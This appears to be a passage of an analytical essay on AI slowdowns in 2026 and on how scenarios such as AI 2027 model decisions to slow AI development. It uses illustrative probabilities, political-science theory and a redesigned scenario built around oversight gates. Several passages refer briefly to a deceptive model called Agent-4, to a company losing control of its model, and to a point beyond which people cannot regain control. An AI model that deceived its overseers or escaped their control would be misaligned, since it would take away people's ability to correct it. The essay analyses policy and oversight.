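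Gradual drift therefore fits 2026 best, and many of the small pushes came from incidents. This judgement is provisional. If Congress passed a waiting period in 2027, historians might well date the slowdown from the Hugging Face attack or Amodei's September essay.

### A turning point, a passing phase or a sales pitch

Two days after Amodei's first essay, Cheng (2026) asked in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* whether it was a turning point, and called it a rare moment for the leading companies to agree on something so critical. Later events strengthened the case that it was a turning point. Both companies gave up time and probably revenue, though no law required it, and in under six months Amodei went from calling existing policies insufficient to proposing a legal speed limit.

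The political setting may also become more favourable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for new restrictions. A turning point in the strict sense would still need something that made it hard to go back, and so far the companies have made promises they can withdraw.

The second reading is that competition will undo the slowdown. Amodei's own figures support it. He calls six weeks a very substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week delay at Anthropic shortened the lead over China by six weeks, it would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of that lead. The company could accept that once, perhaps twice, but not every time it trained a model. Mowshowitz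 thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has ways of managing the Chinese threat. Much of Anthropic's research also continues, so the lead would probably shrink by less than six weeks.

Commercial pressure is more immediate. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, so it now has public investors who may object if Google takes its customers. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. But one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a year of delays.

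The rise in the share price gives some support to the third reading, that caution serves the companies' own interests. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was marketing ahead of the share sale, but does not endorse it. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that rules for frontier companies would let the incumbents write the regulations and shut out competitors that are behind them. He also objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. OpenAI may also have had an interest in a pause, since Altman raised the idea while the company was running short of computing power.

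The charge is plausible for some measures and weak for others. Large companies can pay for audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones, and Amodei admits that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit staff. A waiting period, however, restricts the company that has just advanced the frontier, while a competitor that is catching up can use its own models immediately. A leader that wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to choose that rule. Motives also matter less once a proposal becomes law, because the law would bind Anthropic whether or not Amodei was sincere.

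### Whether progress slowed

No available measure shows that overall AI progress slowed in 2026, and the most relevant one suggests it sped up. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

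That estimate covers one company and compares one year with the next, so a pause of a few weeks could easily fail to show up in it. It also came before the pretraining delay, whose effects would show only when Anthropic's next model arrived late in 2027 or turned out weaker than expected. Progress could also have been even faster without the pauses, but nobody can observe how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic would have moved if nothing had gone wrong.

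Lifland's estimates suggest that the evidence is missing partly because the effect is small, not just because it is hard to measure. If the pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, no benchmark could detect it. Particular training runs and releases did slow in 2026, which sometimes hurt the companies, but other research continued.

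## What one fork leaves out: repeated chances, reversals and many deciders

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work several times in 2026, and OpenAI restarted some of it within weeks. A scenario with one fork allows only one such decision, and its result usually lasts until the end of the story. The examples below use simple arithmetic to show how much this leaves out. Their probabilities are invented for easy comparison and are not estimates about AI.

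### One vote or twelve chances

Suppose a committee votes once on whether to slow development, with a 0.30 chance of voting yes. Now suppose there is no vote, but in every quarter for three years there is a 0.03 chance that some incident, election or argument leads to a slowdown. The chance that no slowdown begins in those twelve quarters is 0.97^12, or about 0.69, so the chance that at least one begins is about 0.31.

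The totals are almost the same, but the two worlds call for different preparation. A draft law or monitoring device finished a week late is useless if there is a single vote, but if there are twelve chances, it helps from the quarter in which it is finished. If preparation doubles the quarterly chance to 0.06 from the start, the total rises to 0.52. If the work takes a year and a half, so that only the last six quarters benefit, the total still reaches 0.43.

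The worlds also differ after a refusal. In the first, the chance of a slowdown falls to zero once the committee votes no. In the second, after six quarters without a slowdown, the chance that one begins in the remaining six is still 0.17. By then, people who expected a single fork might have stopped trying to bring about a slowdown.

### How long it lasts and what must follow

Suppose a slowdown has a 0.4 chance of ending in each quarter. It then lasts 1/0.4 = 2.5 quarters on average, and its chance of lasting at least a year is 0.6^4, or about 0.13. The chance that the first slowdown begins within three years and lasts at least a year is about 0.04.

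Doubling the quarterly chance that a slowdown starts would raise that figure to 0.07, while halving the chance that one ends, from 0.4 to 0.2, would raise it to 0.13. On these numbers, advocates would gain more by making slowdowns last than by making them more likely to begin, although a story that builds up to a vote draws attention to how they begin.

Even a lasting slowdown is only the first step towards a good outcome. If five later steps each succeed with probability 0.8, all five succeed with probability 0.8^5, or 0.33. Combined with the 0.30 vote, that gives about 0.10. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* needs roughly five such steps, from proof that Agent-4 is deceptive to China's decision not to attack. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms objects that this ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The ending could be unlikely even without miracles, since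 at least one of five steps fails about two times in three when each has a 0.8 chance of success. If Harms is right and each step has a chance of, say, 0.2, all five succeed about three times in 10,000.

### Several companies and shared causes

A single company's vote does little to determine whether AI development slows down if others are close behind. Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Scientific American reports that the company cited arms control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. If three companies each have a 0.30 chance of slowing down and decide independently, the chance that all three do so is about 0.03. Each would need a chance of about 0.67 to bring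 the joint chance up to 0.30.

Like Veld's sequel, *AI 2027 Response* expects several large American developers to stay in the race. It adds that their political influence would complicate nationalisation, which would make it harder for a president to reduce the number of deciders, as the slowdown ending requires.

All these calculations assume that the results are independent, which is unrealistic. A president who refuses a slowdown in March will probably refuse in June for the same reasons. A government that can organise inspections is probably also better at the later steps, and rival executives react to the same incidents. The table compares full independence with the opposite extreme, in which one shared cause determines every result.

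| Event | Independent results | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A slowdown begins within twelve quarters | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| A slowdown survives a year | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Five later steps all succeed | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Three companies all slow down | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Positive correlation lowers the first figure, because only one of the twelve chances has to succeed, and extra chances help less if they tend to fail together. It raises the other three, which require everything to go right. The real figures lie between the columns. For example, if half of all slowdowns are fragile and have a 0.7 chance of ending each quarter, while the other half are sturdy and have a 0.1 chance, the average is still 0.4, but the chance that a slowdown lasts a year is 0.33, because the sturdy half usually survives.

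Repeated chances matter most when something changes between them, such as an election or a serious incident. If the same president refuses twelve times on the same evidence, that is close to a single refusal.

One rival's restraint can also encourage another to speed up, which could make the chance that all of them slow down even lower than if they decided independently. *LessDoom*, by sergey, argues that an American slowdown would make a Chinese victory much more likely and criticises *AI 2027* for leaving out that ending. A commenter on the post replies that when one side of a race slows down, the other has room to do the same. Google's releases in the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI was holding back, support sergey's view over the commenter's. But Google had only a few months to respond, and no agreement gave it a reason to wait.

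### When a short period is decisive

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for something close to a fork. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a later outcome. The choice then becomes hard to reverse through path dependence, in which people adapt to the new arrangement and gain reasons to keep it.

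The definition of a critical juncture doesn't require change. If a committee seriously considers slowing down and narrowly decides to continue, it has still been through one. Leaving out such near misses would bias a study in the same way as looking only at technologies that did slow down.

Capoccia and Kelemen rate a juncture by how much it raises the probability of the outcome, how close to certain the outcome then is, and how short the juncture is compared with the time its effects take to unfold. They suggest this formula:

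criticalness = (P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ / T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is the probability after it. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome. Suppose a vote takes a month and raises the chance of a catastrophe two years later from 0.1 to 0.6. The vote's score is 0.5/1.51 × ln 24, or about 1.05. If many small decisions spread over two years raised the chance by the same amount, and the catastrophe came two years after the last decision, the score would be zero, because T₁ and T₂ would be equal and ln 1 = 0. Capoccia and Kelemen mean the formula as an aid to argument and don't want historians to calculate real scores.

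They distinguish junctures from tipping points, where a cause builds up for years until it passes a threshold. The outcome grows more likely throughout those years, even though the last step looks dramatic. American reactor orders before Three Mile Island fit a tipping point better than a fork.

Their example from European law is even more useful for thinking about AI. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights that they can use in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national laws. Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that these rulings were a turning point. The court had a lasting interest in extending European law and a steady supply of cases, so it could well have made the same rulings later. The doctrines also took until 1979 to become established across the member states.

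Capoccia and Kelemen give more weight to an article of the 1958 Treaty of Rome that lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European court. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. The article gave the court cases, and so repeated chances to rule. A law that created waiting periods for AI, as Amodei proposes, could likewise create repeated chances to decide, and passing it may matter more than the decision on any one model.

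### Change without a decisive moment

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) describes four ways rules can change. The most likely one depends on whether opponents can block a change and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules. The last column applies each to AI.

| Kind of change | What happens | Most likely when | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
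| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Opponents are weak and rules leave little discretion | A treaty replaces companies' own safety policies |
| Layering | New rules go on top of old ones | Opponents are strong and rules leave little discretion | Congress adds a waiting period to existing testing duties |
| Drift | Rules stay the same while circumstances change | Opponents are strong and rules leave much discretion | A cap on training compute restricts less as methods improve |
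| Conversion | People apply the same rules in a new way | Opponents are weak and rules leave much discretion | An agency starts treating small updates as new models |

Drift in this sense is narrower than the general movement between racing and slowing seen in 2026. It can end a slowdown particularly easily because nobody has to repeal anything. If better algorithms let a company train a much stronger model within an old legal limit, racing can resume.

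AI companies and security officials can block many proposals, so Mahoney and Thelen's theory suggests that layering (adding new rules to existing ones) and drift (leaving rules unchanged while circumstances alter their effects) are more likely than a treaty that replaces the existing rules all at once. Strong opponents may be unable to stop an addition that looks minor, and several additions can together make a large change.

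Enforcement can also change what a law does. When Congress set up the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, a political compromise left it very weak. But its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts interpreted the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. A scenario based only on the law as passed would have got the outcome wrong. Enforcement can weaken a law too, for example if a regulator lets small updates skip a waiting period.

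### Why a chain of events sounds likely

A story with one fork and a clear sequence of consequences tends to seem more probable than it is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason, but the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for a suspension.

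This mistake is the conjunction fallacy. People are especially likely to make it when one event seems to cause the other, because they find it easier to judge how well the cause explains the effect than how likely both are to happen. Mentioning Poland may also explain part of the difference, since forecasters in the first group may not have thought of it. A scenario can help in the same way, by reminding readers of a neglected danger. But each added detail makes the whole story less probable, even if it makes the story more convincing. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, suggests counting the details that a favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

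Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. In the invented numbers above, five steps at 0.8 each have a 0.33 chance of all happening, and twelve chances at 0.03 each give a 0.31 chance of at least one success. Most readers would probably find the first much easier to believe, because it makes a good plot, while in the second something improbable keeps failing to happen.

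People make this error less often when they count cases instead of judging percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. Scenario writers can do the same by estimating how many of 100 versions of a story would include each event.

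### The case for a single fork

A single fork still has advantages. Readers can remember one vote and describe it to people who will never read the scenario. They can also see who is responsible, as with the ten committee members in *AI 2027*. With twelve chances to slow down, each refusal seems minor, because removing one quarter from the earlier example lowers the chance of a slowdown by only about two percentage points. Every official can then leave the decision to the next, and if they all do, there is no slowdown. A deadline, even an artificial one, makes it harder to justify leaving the decision to someone else.

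A fork is easy to remember, but that has a drawback. sergey predicts that most people will ignore the disclaimers in *AI 2027* and read the good ending as a policy recommendation. Still, a detailed scenario would not influence policy if nobody discussed it.

Some historical decisions also resemble a fork. Capoccia and Kelemen draw on Henry Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*, which covers the month before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Turner counts barely a dozen people whose choices mattered and concludes that they could have chosen differently. A military government was a realistic alternative, because the army could have kept order and the Nazis were losing votes. One month of decisions led to a regime that lasted twelve years. An account of gradual change would miss how much depended on those few people. But Turner also thinks a return to full democracy was no longer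 possible by January. Earlier events had already removed the best option, much as the committee in *AI 2027* votes after the chance for early talks with China has gone.

The most important argument for a single fork in AI scenarios is that AI progress could become very fast. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers several bottlenecks, such as diminishing returns and costly experiments, that could prevent AI from greatly speeding up its own development, and finds none of them decisive. Much faster progress might also come just as dangerous abilities appear and older alignment methods stop working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully self-improving AI is not inevitable but could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". If progress is that fast, the important choices might all fall within a few weeks.

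### How speed sets the number of chances

Suppose it would take human researchers three years to get from the first serious warning to the point where people can no longer regain control. A government needs three months to reach a decision, and a company's board needs two weeks. The table, which again uses invented numbers, shows how many decisions each could complete between those two points.

| Speed of AI research | Time available | Government decisions | Board decisions |
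|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 3 years | 12 | 78 |
| 2x | 18 months | 6 | 39 |
| 4x | 9 months | 3 | 19 |
| 12x | 3 months | 1 | 6 |
| 25x | about 6 weeks | 0 | 3 |
| 50x | about 3 weeks | 0 | 1 |

At the human pace, the government has twelve quarterly chances to act, as in the first example. At 12x it has one. At higher speeds, only the company can act in time, unless officials have agreed in advance what they will do. This helps explain why *AI 2027* gives the choice to one company's committee, while *AI 2040*, whose fork comes earlier, gives it to a president.

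The speed also depends on earlier decisions. Suppose a company spends two weeks at 25x and its board then limits research to 4x. The remaining work would take about six months, long enough for two government decisions. A modest early slowdown can help even if it solves nothing itself, because it gives slower institutions time to act. Each increase in speed removes later chances to act.

A writer who expects research to speed up 50-fold within a few months has good reason to use one fork. At 2x or 4x, a single fork would leave out most of the opportunities to choose between racing and slowing down. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, which is closer to these slower cases, although the pace could still rise.

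### A two-ending scenario, redesigned

A scenario might have the board of a leading American company vote in 2029 on whether to keep using its newest model for research. In one ending, the company keeps using the model and loses control of it. In the other, the company stops, solves alignment and helps bring about a treaty. A redesign can keep the vote but add other decisions, a way back to racing and a slowdown that nobody chose. Each addition needs signs that an observer could check.

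| Part of the story | Who decides | What happens | Observable signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gate: before training | The board | It delays training until security improves | Chips reserved for training serve customers; staff move to security |
| Second gate: before the model does research | The board, watched by outside evaluators | It keeps the model out of research for 90 days | Logs show no research by the new model; software progress slows |
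| Third gate: before the model runs the company's security | A government agency | It refuses permission | People still approve every change to access rights |
| Route back to racing | The board and the agency, in small steps | They shorten the waits after a rival catches up | More updates count as minor; safety staff return to product work |
| Slowdown nobody chose | Investors, or trade officials with other aims | Chips or money run short | Companies cancel data centres; safety budgets shrink too |

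Only people inside the company can see the first sign at the second gate, so the redesign needs evaluators with access to the company's systems. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* already recommends that laboratories track the pace of software progress as an early warning. The last row follows sergey's suggestion that trade wars could disrupt chipmaking enough to slow AI on their own. The safety budget helps observers tell this from a deliberate slowdown, in which safety spending should hold steady or rise.

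The writer can then ask how 100 versions of the story would turn out. Suppose a chip shortage slows progress before the first gate in 10 of them. Of the other 90, the board delays training in 9 and keeps the model out of research in 27, and the agency refuses permission in 9. In the remaining 45, the race continues from beginning to end.

Of the 55 slowdowns, suppose 30 give way to racing within a year. These include 8 of the 10 chip shortages, which end when supplies recover, and 22 of the 45 deliberate slowdowns. The other 25 last longer than a year, but some still fail because the alignment research doesn't succeed. The original scenario covers the uninterrupted race and the best of the lasting slowdowns. It omits the slowdown that begins and then collapses, which is more common in this example than one that lasts. That case deserves a third ending, perhaps the one sergey found missing,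 in which a Chinese company overtakes the American one during the pause.

By these counts, a policy would help most by keeping deliberate slowdowns from collapsing. If requiring every exemption to be public halved the number that collapsed, from 22 to 11, lasting slowdowns would rise from 25 to 36. To get the same increase by starting more slowdowns, the board or the agency would have to choose to slow down in about 22 more of the 100 versions.

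With three gates, two possible results at each and several ways back, there are too many versions for a writer to tell in full or for readers to remember. The board's vote at the second gate could remain the main scene, since 27 of the 45 deliberate slowdowns begin there. The story would then return to the board when the 90 days end and the board has to decide again.
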